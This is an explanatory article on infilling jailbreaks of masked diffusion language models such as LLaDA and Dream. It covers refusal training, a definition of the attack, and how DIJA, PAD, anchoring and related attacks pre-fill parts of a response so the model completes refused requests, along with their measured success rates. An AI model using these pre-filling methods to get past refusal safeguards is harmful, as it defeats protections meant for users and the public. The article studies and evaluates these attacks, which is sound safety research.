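# Infilling jailbreaks of masked diffusion language models

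## How masked diffusion models write, and how they are taught to refuse

A masked diffusion language model writes by filling in blanks. It starts with a response in which every position is blank and fills the positions over several rounds, using the text already present on both sides of each gap. Most chatbots instead write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train both kinds of model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In an infilling jailbreak, someone fixes parts of the answer in advance and leaves the model to fill the gaps. Researchers found in 2025 that this often gets a masked diffusion model to complete a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

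### Two ways to generate text

Modern language models are still by and large autoregressive, as Dieleman noted in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Formally, it splits the probability of a text $x$ of $L$ tokens into a product:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

Here $x^i$ is the token at position $i$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The split follows from the chain rule of probability and holds exactly for any distribution over texts. The modelling choice is to train the network to predict each token only from the ones before it, so in the basic scheme, generating a text of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the network.

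Masked diffusion models do not write in a fixed direction. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such model, LLaDA, and described it through a forward and a reverse process. With probability $t$, called the masking rate, the forward process independently replaces each token with a mask, a special token that marks a position still to be filled. The text is intact at $t = 0$ and fully masked at $t = 1$. A neural network learns the reverse process, which runs from $t = 1$ back to $t = 0$. The network is a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, without the restriction that stops each position from using information from later ones.

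Nie and colleagues also ran a test that shows the difference in direction. They took 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems, gave a model one line and asked for the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.7 when supplying the following line and 34.3 when supplying the preceding one. LLaDA scored 48.8 and 42.4, so it was worse than GPT-4o at supplying the following line but almost as good backwards as forwards.

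### The training loss

Training needs only text and random numbers. For each training text the procedure draws a masking rate, hides tokens at that rate, and has the network predict the hidden ones. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_t}\left[\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,x_t^i = M}\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

In this formula, $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ is its masked copy, and $M$ is the mask token. The term $p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)$ is the probability the network assigns to the true token at position $i$, given the visible tokens on both sides. The negative logarithm of this probability, the cross-entropy, is near zero when the probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The sum covers only masked positions, so copying visible tokens does not reduce the loss. $\mathbb{E}$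 denotes the average over training texts, masking rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and random choices of which tokens to mask.

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the weight $1/t$ as keeping the loss on one scale across masking rates. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about ten tokens and the weight counts each ten times, while a rate of 0.5 hides about fifty and the weight counts each twice, so the total is roughly 100 in both cases. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on the weight's effect on individual tokens, which is to give more importance to predictions in nearly finished text. The weight also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of real text. A masked diffusion model therefore learns by making real text probable, as an autoregressive model does, but it optimizes a bound rather than the exact value.

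Earlier masked models such as BERT, a 2018 Google network for analysing text, hid a fixed share of the tokens. LLaDA's masking rate covers the whole range, so the network trains on texts with a single gap, with half their words missing, and with every word missing, and the gaps can fall anywhere. Nie and colleagues also note that the ideal prediction depends only on the visible tokens, so the network does not need $t$ as an input. It receives only the partly filled text, with no record of how far generation has got or where the visible words came from.

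### From blanks to a response

To answer a request, the software places the request in front, unmasked, and a row of masks behind it. Someone has to choose the length of that row and the number of rounds beforehand. One round is a denoising step, and the loop goes like this:

1. The network reads the request and the current state of the response, and predicts a token for every masked position at once.
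2. A selection rule decides which of these predictions to keep. The remaining positions go back to being masks.
3. The next step starts from the fuller response, and the loop repeats until no masks remain.

With eight positions and four steps, for instance, the first step makes eight predictions and keeps two. The second uses those two words to predict the other six, and keeps two more. In general, a step from rate $t$ down to a lower rate $s$ turns a fraction $s/t$ of its predictions back into masks, so the fractions here are three quarters, two thirds, one half and zero.

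In theory the choice of which predictions to keep should be random, but developers often keep those in which the network has most confidence. Nie and colleagues compared selection rules on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For the raw LLaDA model, keeping the most confident predictions raised accuracy from 52.3% to 64.7%. For the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, the same rule cut accuracy from 72.0% to 12.9%, because short responses had been padded with end-of-text tokens during fine-tuning and the rule then produced far too many of them. They fixed this by dividing the response into blocks, finishing the blocks from left to right, and applying the confidence rule only inside each block, which brought accuracy to 73.8%. So even a masked diffusion model often works through its blocks from left to right, while filling each block in any order.

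In the standard procedure, once the rule keeps a token, later steps neither change it nor mask it again (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2026, *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*). An early mistake therefore stays in the text, and later tokens have to fit around it. Some newer designs can revise tokens they have already placed. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) lists built-in error correction among the components of recent open models. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks and can revise any token in the current block of 256 until the block is finished, after which the block is frozen (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*).

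Within a step of the loop, the network also predicts each blank separately. It uses the text as it stood at the start of the step but not the words it is adding to other blanks in the same step, so two words that are each sensible on their own can clash.

An example shows both two-sided reading and the risk of a clash. Suppose a user wants a sentence about a pet, and the response so far reads "She fed the ____ before it ____ at the guests." The probabilities below are invented.

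| | First blank | Second blank |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | dog 0.45, cat 0.40, other 0.15 | barked 0.50, hissed 0.30, other 0.20 |
| Step 2 | dog 0.88, cat 0.01, other 0.11 | barked (kept from step 1) |

In step 1, the network gives "dog" and "cat" similar probabilities. Its most confident prediction is "barked", so the rule keeps that word and masks the first blank again. In step 2, the network uses "barked", to the right of the remaining blank, and the probability of "dog" nearly doubles. If the rule had kept "hissed" instead, the probability of "cat" would have risen just as sharply. An autoregressive model that had written only "She fed the" would not yet have had the verb or the mention of guests as context, and might well have written "baby" next.

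If the software fills both blanks in step 1 by drawing at random from the two distributions separately, it will write "cat" and "barked" together with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. If "barked" were already in place, the network would give "cat" a probability of only 0.01. Using more steps makes such mismatches less common but takes longer. Yamabe and Sakuma use 128 steps for 128 tokens by default, or one new token per step. DiffusionGemma produces about twenty tokens per pass, and its developers add sampling rules to keep tokens chosen at the same time compatible.

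### Infilling as a native operation

In the pet sentence, most of the words were in place before the first step. Such words are fixed text, meaning response tokens that are set before generation begins and that the model reads but cannot change. Infilling means generating the masked parts of a text whose other parts are fixed. A masked diffusion model does this with the loop just described, except that the loop starts from a partly filled response instead of a fully masked one. LLaDA's published sampling procedure copies every position that is not a mask and predicts the others, and it treats tokens supplied by a person the same way as tokens generated in the previous step.

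A masked diffusion model needs no special training to fill gaps, because the random masking of its training texts has already given it gaps of every size in every place, with text on both sides. Ye and colleagues list infilling and generation in arbitrary order among the abilities that their diffusion model Dream gets from this way of modelling text. An autoregressive model can fill gaps too, but it cannot see the text after a gap unless that text is moved before the gap, in the prompt or in the training data. On a test of filling in missing code, Nie and colleagues report 73.8 for the base version of LLaDA and 73.3 for LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model from Meta of about the same size, so the diffusion model's advantage on this test is mainly convenience.

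Infilling has ordinary uses. An editor can keep the first and last sentences of a paragraph and have the model rewrite the middle. A business can supply the headings of a form, or the field names of a data record, and have the model fill in only the values. A programmer can supply the opening and return line of a function and ask for its body. Rigid formats suit diffusion models even when no text is fixed in advance, because the models can fill in the predictable parts all at once. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives examples of data extraction and code repair that DiffusionGemma finished in two or three steps. Removing infilling to make a model safer would therefore remove one of the reasons to use it.

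### The models

Four open models appear often in research on infilling jailbreaks. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters. A team from Renmin University of China and Ant Group trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs. LLaDA-1.5, described in *LLaDA 1.5* (2025), is LLaDA after further training on preferences between responses. The University of Hong Kong and Huawei made Dream, which has 7 billion parameters, by retraining Alibaba's autoregressive model Qwen2.5 to fill masks. MMaDA handles images as well as text. The version that Yamabe and Sakuma tested has had no safety training, so it is a useful comparison.

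These models date from 2025, and open diffusion models have since become larger and better. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the family up to 100 billion parameters. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) stayed at 8 billion but trained on 12 trillion tokens. Its instruction-following model, iLLaDA, beats LLaDA's by 14.5 points on a mathematics benchmark and by 16.5 on a programming one. iLLaDA uses masking throughout pre-training and fine-tuning, so the account of training and decoding above also fits it. That account fits DiffusionGemma less closely because of its random tokens.

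Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma with open weights in 2026. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, so the two can be compared fairly directly. DiffusionGemma scores 73.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, while Gemma 4 scores 82.3. But DiffusionGemma is faster, generating nearly 1,500 tokens a second on one graphics processor, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 in its fastest configuration.

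Mercury 3, which the American company Inception announced on October 19, 2026, is the strongest commercial diffusion model. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast models of OpenAI and Anthropic, across a range of benchmarks and generates more than 1,000 tokens a second. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, places it level with the low and middle tiers of those companies' models. Diffusion models have thus reached the class that businesses use for customer support and other high-volume work, though the top tier is still autoregressive. The published attacks mostly concern smaller open models from 2025, so their numbers may not hold for Mercury 3.

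### Refusal training

A model trained only to predict text will answer a harmful request much as it answers any other. Refusal training then teaches it to decline by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on preferences for refusals over compliant answers.

Pairing requests with refusals is the simpler procedure, a case of supervised fine-tuning. An autoregressive model learns such a refusal from left to right, token by token. For a masked diffusion model the developers reuse the pre-training loss with one change: they mask only the response and leave the prompt intact. If $p_0$ is the prompt, $r_0$ the desired response and $r_t$ the response after masking at rate $t$, the loss becomes

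$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,p_0,\,r_0,\,r_t}\left[\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,r_t^i = M}\log p_\theta(r_0^i \mid p_0, r_t)\right]$$

LLaDA and Dream both learned to follow instructions this way. To teach a model to refuse, the developer pairs a harmful request with a refusal as the desired response, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." At a masking rate of about one half, the network might see the request followed by "I'm ____, but I ____ help ____ that", and training raises the probability of "sorry", "can't" and "with" in the three gaps. On another pass over the same example, the rate might be close to 1, so the network has to produce the refusal from the request alone, much as it must at the start of a real conversation. Any visible part of the response in this training comes from a refusal, which matters when an attacker supplies the visible part instead.

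Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, raising the probability of the response marked as better relative to the other. For a harmful request, the better response is the refusal. An autoregressive model can compute the probability of a complete response exactly by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. A masked diffusion model can only estimate a bound on that probability, by averaging over many random maskings of the response, and the estimates are noisy. Nie and colleagues found that the plain form of the bound needed more than 1,000 random maskings to give a stable estimate, while a variant that masks an exact number of tokens each time needed 128. This noise also makes the comparison between two responses less reliable, and variance-reduced preference optimization, the method behind LLaDA-1.5, is designed to reduce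 it.

Both procedures work when a user simply asks for something harmful. Jeung and colleagues gave the released versions of LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream further refusal training, using harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 14.6% to 5.0% for LLaDA, from 12.7% to 7.1% for LLaDA-1.5, and from 0.2% to zero for Dream, but Dream's mathematics score also dropped from 57.2 to 46.9. When they used variance-reduced preference optimization instead, the rate fell to 2.5% for LLaDA and 11.0% for LLaDA-1.5, and none of the three models lost more than about a point in mathematics.

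Rates like these depend on the requests and on the judge. Yamabe and Sakuma used 100 requests from JBB-Behaviors and had GPT-4o decide which answers were harmful. Without any attack, they measured harmful-answer rates of 2.0% for LLaDA and 1.0% for LLaDA-1.5, well below the figures Jeung and colleagues reported for the same two models. The rate for MMaDA, which had no safety training, was 79.7%. The gap between MMaDA and the other two is only a rough measure of the effect of refusal training, since the models differ in other ways.

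How the released models learned to refuse is only partly known. Nie and colleagues write that LLaDA had supervised fine-tuning, on data covering code, mathematics, instruction following and structured data, and no reinforcement learning. Jeung and colleagues note that the alignment pipelines of LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream are not public, so they had to add their own training on top of the finished models.

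## What counts as an infilling jailbreak

Not every attack that involves blanks is an infilling jailbreak. An attack counts as one if it meets four conditions:

1. The developers trained the model to refuse the request.
2. The prompt states the request in plain words.
3. Some positions of the response hold fixed text before generation begins.
4. The model fills the remaining positions, and the harmful content appears there.

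The request must be in plain words because many older jailbreaks hide what the user wants. Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Devil Behind the Mask* that their attack leaves the harmful request intact, with no rewriting, role-play or cover story. If a model completes such a request, disguise can't be the reason, and the fixed text is the most likely cause.

### The attack as a probability distribution

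Let $q$ be the request, $F$ the set of fixed positions in the response, $f^i$ the token at fixed position $i$, and $B$ the set of blank positions. The starting state $z_0$ has $f^i$ at each position in $F$ and a mask at each position in $B$. If the model filled every blank in a single step, the probability of a finished response $r$ would be

$$P_\theta(r \mid q, z_0) = \prod_{i \in F} \mathbf{1}[r^i = f^i]\;\prod_{i \in B} p_\theta(r^i \mid q, z_0)$$

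The first product is 1 if the response keeps every fixed token and 0 if it changes even one. The second multiplies the model's predictions for the blanks. Wen and colleagues describe their attack with a formula of this kind, but it is exact only for one step, because the model predicts the blanks within a step separately. Over $K$ steps, each new prediction also depends on the words kept so far, so the probability is a sum over all the routes from the starting state to the finished response:

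$$P_\theta(r \mid q, z_0) = \sum_{z_1, \dots, z_{K-1}}\;\prod_{k=1}^{K} P_\theta(z_k \mid q, z_{k-1}), \qquad z_K = r$$

Here $z_k$ is the response after step $k$, and each factor covers one round of predicting and re-masking. If $F$ is empty, this is ordinary generation, which Yamabe and Sakuma write in essentially the same way, starting from a fully masked response. If $F$ contains only the opening positions, this is the older prefilling attack.

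The formula also explains why the model cannot delete the fixed text. The standard procedure never re-masks a token, so every route from $z_0$ keeps every fixed token. A response that lacks one has probability zero, however strongly the developers trained the model to refuse. Models that can revise their own words, such as DiffusionGemma, do not guarantee that the fixed text will remain, so the software would have to put it back after each step, as the procedure in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) does.

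The guarantee covers only the fixed positions. The formula doesn't force the model to fill the blanks with harmful text, although Wen and colleagues argue that a model that must fill them coherently can hardly refuse. If the fixed text is the word "First", the model can still continue with "I can't help with that". The output can no longer be a refusal from start to finish, but whether the model refuses inside the blanks depends on the probabilities it learned in training.

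### Three kinds of fixed text

The published attacks differ mainly in what they fix. Suppose a bakery has trained its chatbot never to reveal the recipe for its chocolate cake, and a customer asks for exactly that. The response could start in any of these states:

| What is fixed | Response before the first denoising step |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary use) | ____ |
| Neutral phrases | The cake starts with ____. The baker then adds ____ and bakes it for ____. |
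| Ordering words | First ____ Then ____ Finally ____ |
| Scattered words of an existing answer | ____ ____ ____ with ____ ____ ____ ____ in ____ ____ ____ ____ for ____ ____ |

In the last row each blank hides one word. In the others it stands for a run of masks.

DIJA, the attack that Wen and colleagues published in July 2025, is distinguished by the neutral phrases between its blanks. These phrases are harmless in themselves and keep the text fluent, while the blanks sit where the sensitive details would go. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, say that DIJA interleaves harmful tokens with masks, but Wen and colleagues define the text between the masks as benign. The only harmful words they leave visible are in the request. Wen and colleagues also call the request and the partly filled answer together a "prompt", since the attacker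 submits both. Here, "prompt" means only the request, and the text after it is a partly filled response.

PAD, which appeared the same month, fixes much less of the response. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) spread a few ordering words over an otherwise masked response. They chose these words by studying answers in which autoregressive models had complied with harmful requests. When they masked the sensitive content and the rarer words, ordering words survived best. These words don't depend on the topic, so the same few can serve for a cake recipe or a harmful request. They do make the response look like a set of instructions, which a refusal seldom is. If the model works block by block and the first block complies, it has to fit the later blocks to its own compliant text as well as the attacker's words.

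Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, take their fixed text from another model's answer to the same request. They keep scattered words and mask the rest, including any openly harmful words. The last row of the table comes from the answer "Beat the butter with the sugar, then fold in the cocoa and bake for forty minutes." The three remaining words name no ingredient, but they indicate the answer's grammar at several points.

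Gan and colleagues' attack masks a similar share of the text to DIJA. On three sets of harmful requests, they measured 80% to 81% for their own attack and 73% to 79% for DIJA. They argue that the important difference is how much the visible words reveal about the particular answer. DIJA's phrases mostly set out a format, while the scattered words in their attack give clues to one specific answer.

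Reusing an existing answer raises a question about the fourth condition. The attacker already has a harmful answer, so a success is better evidence that the target's refusals are weak than that the attacker gained new information. And if too much of the old answer stays visible, the harm may lie in the fixed text instead of in what the model wrote. In a preliminary test, Gan and colleagues masked as little as 30% of a harmful answer. At that level, a judge who reads the completed text mostly sees words that the target model did not choose. Their full method masks the openly harmful text that remains, which makes it much easier to attribute the result to the model.

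### Borderline cases

Several other techniques involve blanks, masks or diffusion models without meeting all four conditions.

| Case | Trained to refuse? | Plain words? | Fixed text at the start? | Infilling jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank typed into a prompt for an autoregressive model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Disguised request, fully masked response | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disguised request, partly filled response | Yes | No | Yes | Combined attack |
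| Tokens forced in midway through generation | Yes | Yes | No | No, but closely related |
| Diffusion model used to write prompts for another model | Yes | Varies | No | No |
| Form that asks for private data | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |

Suppose a customer types "Complete this sentence: the secret ingredient is ____" to an autoregressive chatbot. The underscores are ordinary characters in the prompt, and the model writes a new response from its first token, which can begin a refusal. The customer may still get the secret, but through clever prompting rather than infilling, because no part of the response was in place beforehand. *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mask is a normal input for a diffusion model. However, an underscore typed into the prompt becomes a mask only if the software converts it.

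A disguised request fails the plain-words condition. For example, the customer might ask for a bedtime story in which the baker teaches an apprentice to make the cake, step by step. Wen and colleagues compare DIJA with attacks of this type, including ReNeLLM, which rewrites a harmful request and nests it in an innocent scenario. If the response starts fully masked, the attack doesn't use infilling, even if the target is a diffusion model.

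MaskForge combines the two. Ma and colleagues have another language model write the prompt and the partly filled answer as separate inputs, so the prompt can reword the request while the response contains fixed text. If such an attack succeeds, the cause may be the new wording, the fixed text or both, and separating these causes requires a test that changes one and holds the other constant. MaskForge's results are therefore weaker evidence about infilling alone than those from DIJA, which leaves the request unchanged.

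Attacks that tamper with the decoder midway are the hardest to classify. Yamabe and Sakuma built an "anchoring" attack to measure how much damage a few compliant words can do. At a chosen denoising step, they replace the model's predictions with an existing harmful answer. The usual rule then re-masks most of it, and the model continues from what remains. In a 128-token response, intervening at step 16 of 128 leaves about 16 tokens of the harmful answer in place. The model then fills in the blanks around a few scattered words of an existing answer, much as in the attack by Gan and colleagues. In the formula, $z_{16}$ replaces $z_0$.

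Researchers disagree about how to classify these attacks. Yamabe and Sakuma group DIJA and PAD with attacks that intervene in denoising, not those that change only the prompt. Bach and colleagues separate attacks that alter the initial state, such as DIJA and PAD, from anchoring, which alters a later state. The first grouping reflects what the attacker needs to control, and the second when the attack begins. The definition here follows the second because "fixed text" means text set before generation begins.

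Bach and colleagues also measured how strongly the model leaned toward refusal before it had kept any tokens. They took the ratio of the probability it gave to refusal words such as "sorry" to the probability it gave to compliant words such as "sure". They then checked how often this ratio was higher for a harmful request than for a benign one, where 50% would be chance. The figure was 86% for plain harmful requests to LLaDA. It was necessarily the same with anchoring, because that attack had not yet started. PAD lowered it to 42% and DIJA to 23%. On Dream, DIJA lowered it from 90% to 15%.

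The results for PAD (15%) and DIJA (23%) are well below chance, though Bach and colleagues call them near chance. At the first step, the model usually leaned further towards compliance under DIJA than for a benign request. Part of this difference may come from having any fixed text in the response, since the benign requests started from fully masked responses. Either way, DIJA and PAD change the model's predictions from the first step, which anchoring cannot do.

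Attackers can also use a diffusion model against other models. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* describes a procedure that fixes a desired harmful response and has the diffusion model fill in a prompt likely to produce it. The attacker then sends that prompt to a different model. The first stage is infilling in the technical sense, with masks, fixed text and two-sided context. But the model under attack receives an ordinary prompt and none of its response is fixed in advance, so the attack on that model doesn't meet the fixed-text condition. Alotaibi and Ahmed's (2026) survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, lists papers in which a diffusion model generates attacks on language models separately from those in which it is the target.

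In the remaining case, a clinic might give a model a patient's letter and a form with blanks for name, date of birth and telephone number. The field names are fixed text and the model fills in the rest, as in DIJA. This does not meet the first condition, because developers want the model to copy details from a letter the clinic already holds. If the form instead has a blank for a stranger's home address, and the developers trained the model to refuse that request, the case meets all four conditions. It is then an infilling jailbreak, even if the form looks harmless and the clerk did not intend one.

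A related attack extracts private data from a model's training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) consider an attacker who has a redacted copy of that text and uses the model to fill in the redactions. They fine-tuned LLaDA on 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company mail, and masked the email addresses. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of them. An autoregressive model of similar size recovered 35.9% when it used only the text before each address, but it did better than LLaDA when it also used the text after the address to rank its guesses.

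These experiments used base models, which have had no instruction tuning, so the attack had no trained refusal to overcome. Some of Zhang and colleagues' tests have the same limitation, because they target base models as well as MMaDA. Extraction also has a different standard of success. Wang and Asokan count an address only if it matches the training data, whereas a jailbreak judge might count a convincing invented address as compliance with a request that the model should have refused.

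## How well the attacks work, and which part does the work

Researchers measure a jailbreak by trying it on a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how often a judge, usually another language model, marks the output as a success. Infilling jailbreaks score high on such tests, but their scores depend heavily on the test. DIJA succeeds on LLaDA 60% of the time in one study and 83% in another.

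### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the studies use three lists of harmful requests. HarmBench has 400 requests and JailbreakBench has 100 (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*). StrongREJECT has 313, and its developers wanted it to catch "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model stops refusing but gives no useful help.

The crudest score is the keyword success rate. A program searches each output for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. If the bakery's chatbot answers the request for its cake recipe with nonsense, the program finds no refusal and counts a leak. The program can also miss successful attacks. The list that Wen and colleagues use includes words such as "illegal", so a full answer that opens with a legal warning counts as a refusal.

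An evaluator success rate is the share of outputs that a model classifies as fulfilling the harmful request. Wen and colleagues used HarmBench's own classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, for that benchmark and Llama 3 70B for JailbreakBench. StrongREJECT instead uses a fine-tuned model to grade each answer and averages the grades on a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 60 could mean that six answers in ten were fully harmful or that all of them were partly harmful. Several teams also use GPT-4o to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5.

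Keyword and evaluator rates can differ widely. On HarmBench requests to Dream, ReNeLLM, which disguises the request, had a keyword rate of 83.9% but a rate of only 6.5% when a classifier evaluated the responses. The 100% that Wen and colleagues report for DIJA on Dream is also a keyword rate. The figures below are evaluator rates unless noted.

### What the attacks achieved

In DIJA, a helper language model drafts the partly filled response for each request. Wen and colleagues tried two helpers, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the helper, the scores for plain requests and for DIJA were:

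| Model | HarmBench, plain → DIJA | JailbreakBench, plain → DIJA | StrongREJECT score, plain → DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 17.7% → 60.0% | 0.0% → 81.0% | 13.4 → 62.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 16.7% → 58.8% | 1.0% → 82.0% | 14.0 → 63.3 |
| Dream | 0.0% → 60.5% | 0.0% → 88.0% | 0.1 → 52.2 |
| MMaDA | 29.0% → 47.3% | 33.0% → 81.0% | 30.0 → 47.6 |

The classifier flagged none of Dream's responses to plain requests, but Dream's stronger refusals did not protect it on HarmBench, where it was as vulnerable under attack as the two LLaDA models.

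MMaDA seems to have had no safety training, so DIJA had few refusals to remove, but the attack success rate on JailbreakBench still rose from 33% to 81%. Some of that gain must have another cause. Perhaps the fixed phrases give a weak model an outline to follow, which makes its answers look more complete to the judge. LLaDA may get the same help, in which case its rise from 17.7% to 60.0% overstates how many refusals the attack removed. This matters less for Dream, which started at zero.

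Wen and colleagues repeated the HarmBench test three times with the Qwen helper, changing the random seed and the helper's settings, and the rate for LLaDA stayed between 55.0% and 56.3%. DIJA also worked on three diffusion models built for programming, raising their HarmBench rates from 14.5–30.8% to 46.5–52.8%.

PAD's headline success rates are higher, but the evidence for them is weaker. Zhang and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, an older list, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. PAD raised the success rate from 6% to 86% on the instruction-tuned LLaDA. It reached 90% on base LLaDA, 91% on base MMaDA and 97% on the MMaDA version tuned for step-by-step reasoning, but those three models had little or no refusal training. Nearly all the percentages in the comparison are even numbers, as they would be if each sample had 50 requests. At that sample size, the 86%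 rate would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The headline figures also come from the best of four sets of ordering words; the other three scored 18%, 46% and 74% on the instruction-tuned LLaDA.

The attack by Gan and colleagues, which keeps scattered words of another model's harmful answer, did better than DIJA on every model and benchmark they compared. With about 80% of the answer masked, its success rate on HarmBench was 76.0% for LLaDA, 76.5% for Dream and 61.3% for MMaDA. With a reminder to behave responsibly added to the prompt, the HarmBench rate was still between 69.5% and 72.0% on the three models tested, and the JailbreakBench rate went up. Wen and colleagues likewise found that such reminders barely affected DIJA, but Ma and colleagues found that they consistently weakened both DIJA and PAD.

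Newer models may resist these particular attacks better. Ma and colleagues tested DIJA on LLaDA2.0-mini, a small member of the later LLaDA family. DIJA scored 20.7% on HarmBench, hardly more than the 19.1% for plain requests. On JailbreakBench, DIJA scored 29.0% and PAD 8.0%, compared with zero for plain requests. Ma and colleagues think newer training has removed the weaknesses that fixed patterns rely on. Their own attack, MaskForge, still reached 77% to 79% on the same model, but it can also reword the request, so infilling alone might not have worked.

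### Taking DIJA apart

To find out which of DIJA's components explain its success, Wen and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the attack against LLaDA on HarmBench. The full attack's rate here is 55.5%, rather than the 60.0% in the table above, because this test used the Qwen helper.

| Version | Evaluator rate | Keyword rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full DIJA | 55.5% | 96.3% |
| No helper model | 54.8% | 94.5% |
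| No masks | 14.0% | 47.5% |
| No fixed phrases | 16.8% | 53.5% |
| Plain request, for comparison | 17.7% | 49.8% |

The version without a helper used the same stock ordering words for every request and the same number of masks. The rate fell by 0.7 points, or about three requests in 400. Phrases tailored to each request therefore add almost nothing to stock ones, which rules out clever writing by the helper as the main cause of the attack's success. Many older jailbreaks depend on a second model that keeps rewording a request until one version gets through, and DIJA evidently does not. GPT-4o raised the rate to 60.0%, but with 400 requests, each of these figures has a margin of about five points either way.

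The version without masks kept the request and the neutral phrases, and the model wrote its answer in the ordinary way. If the phrases worked by themselves, perhaps by making the request look routine, this version should have scored above a plain request, but it scored slightly below one.

Removing the phrases left a request followed by a block of masks, which is almost exactly how a masked diffusion model starts any response. We would therefore expect a rate near 17.7%, so this version is mainly a control. It does show that the attacker's masks don't confuse the model on their own.

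So neither the phrases nor the gaps between them have any effect alone. However, the test covers only one model and one benchmark, and it doesn't vary the phrases while keeping their positions fixed. For PAD, Zhang and colleagues placed all four sets of ordering words by the same rule, and success on LLaDA still ranged from 18% to 86%, so the wording of the fixed text matters as well as its position.

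Several other results suggest that fixed text mostly affects the blanks near it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues kept the ordering words near the start of the response while lengthening it. On the instruction-tuned LLaDA, success fell from 80% at 512 tokens to 54% at 1,024, as more of the text lay far from any fixed word. Wen and colleagues found that DIJA was often weaker with very long gaps, and also with very short ones, which leave little room for an answer. Gan and colleagues compared scattered words with the same number of words left in long unbroken stretches. Scattering added 58.3 points on HarmBench, which puts the unbroken version at 17.7%, the same as a plain request. But it added only 18 points on JailbreakBench, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

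The order in which the model fills the blanks has little effect on the attack's success. Jeung and colleagues ran DIJA with five filling orders, including left to right, right to left and random. Success rates ranged from 76.9% to 84.4% on LLaDA and from 80.6% to 87.5% on Dream, so a developer could not stop the attack just by making the model write from left to right.

### The same attack under different judges

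Other teams have tested DIJA more than any other infilling jailbreak, so its results best show how much success rates depend on how they are measured. The rates below are for DIJA on models without extra safety training.

| Study | HarmBench, LLaDA | HarmBench, Dream | JailbreakBench, LLaDA | JailbreakBench, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 60.0% | 60.5% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Jeung and colleagues | 82.9% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
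| Ma and colleagues | 75.8% | 74.6% | 70.0% | 79.0% |
| Gan and colleagues | 60.0% | 60.5% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

The studies' attack success rates for LLaDA on HarmBench differ by 23 points. The studies also disagree about which benchmark is harder for it. Wen and colleagues found HarmBench harder by 21 points, while Ma and colleagues, who used the large Qwen3 model as the judge for both benchmarks, found it easier by about 6.

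Gan and colleagues almost certainly reused Wen and colleagues' HarmBench figures for DIJA in the last row, since the two sets match to the decimal on all four models. On JailbreakBench, Gan and colleagues used a different judge, Meta's Llama Guard 4, and report rates 9 to 14 points lower. Their GPT-4o harmfulness scores are identical to Wen and colleagues'. If the outputs are also the same, the change of judge alone accounts for the lower rates.

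PAD's success rate varies more between studies. Zhang and colleagues measured 86% on the instruction-tuned LLaDA with requests from AdvBench. Ma and colleagues measured 56% with 100 requests from the same list.

These studies differ in more than their judges. Ma and colleagues used only 200 of HarmBench's 400 requests, and the helper model, response length and number of denoising steps may also differ between studies. Isolating the effect of the judge would require giving the same outputs to several judges. Wen and colleagues came close to this by having two people rate 100 DIJA outputs on the same five-point scale as GPT-4o. When the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful, GPT-4o's labels matched one person's on 94% of the outputs and the other's on 93%, while the two people's labels matched each other on 96%.

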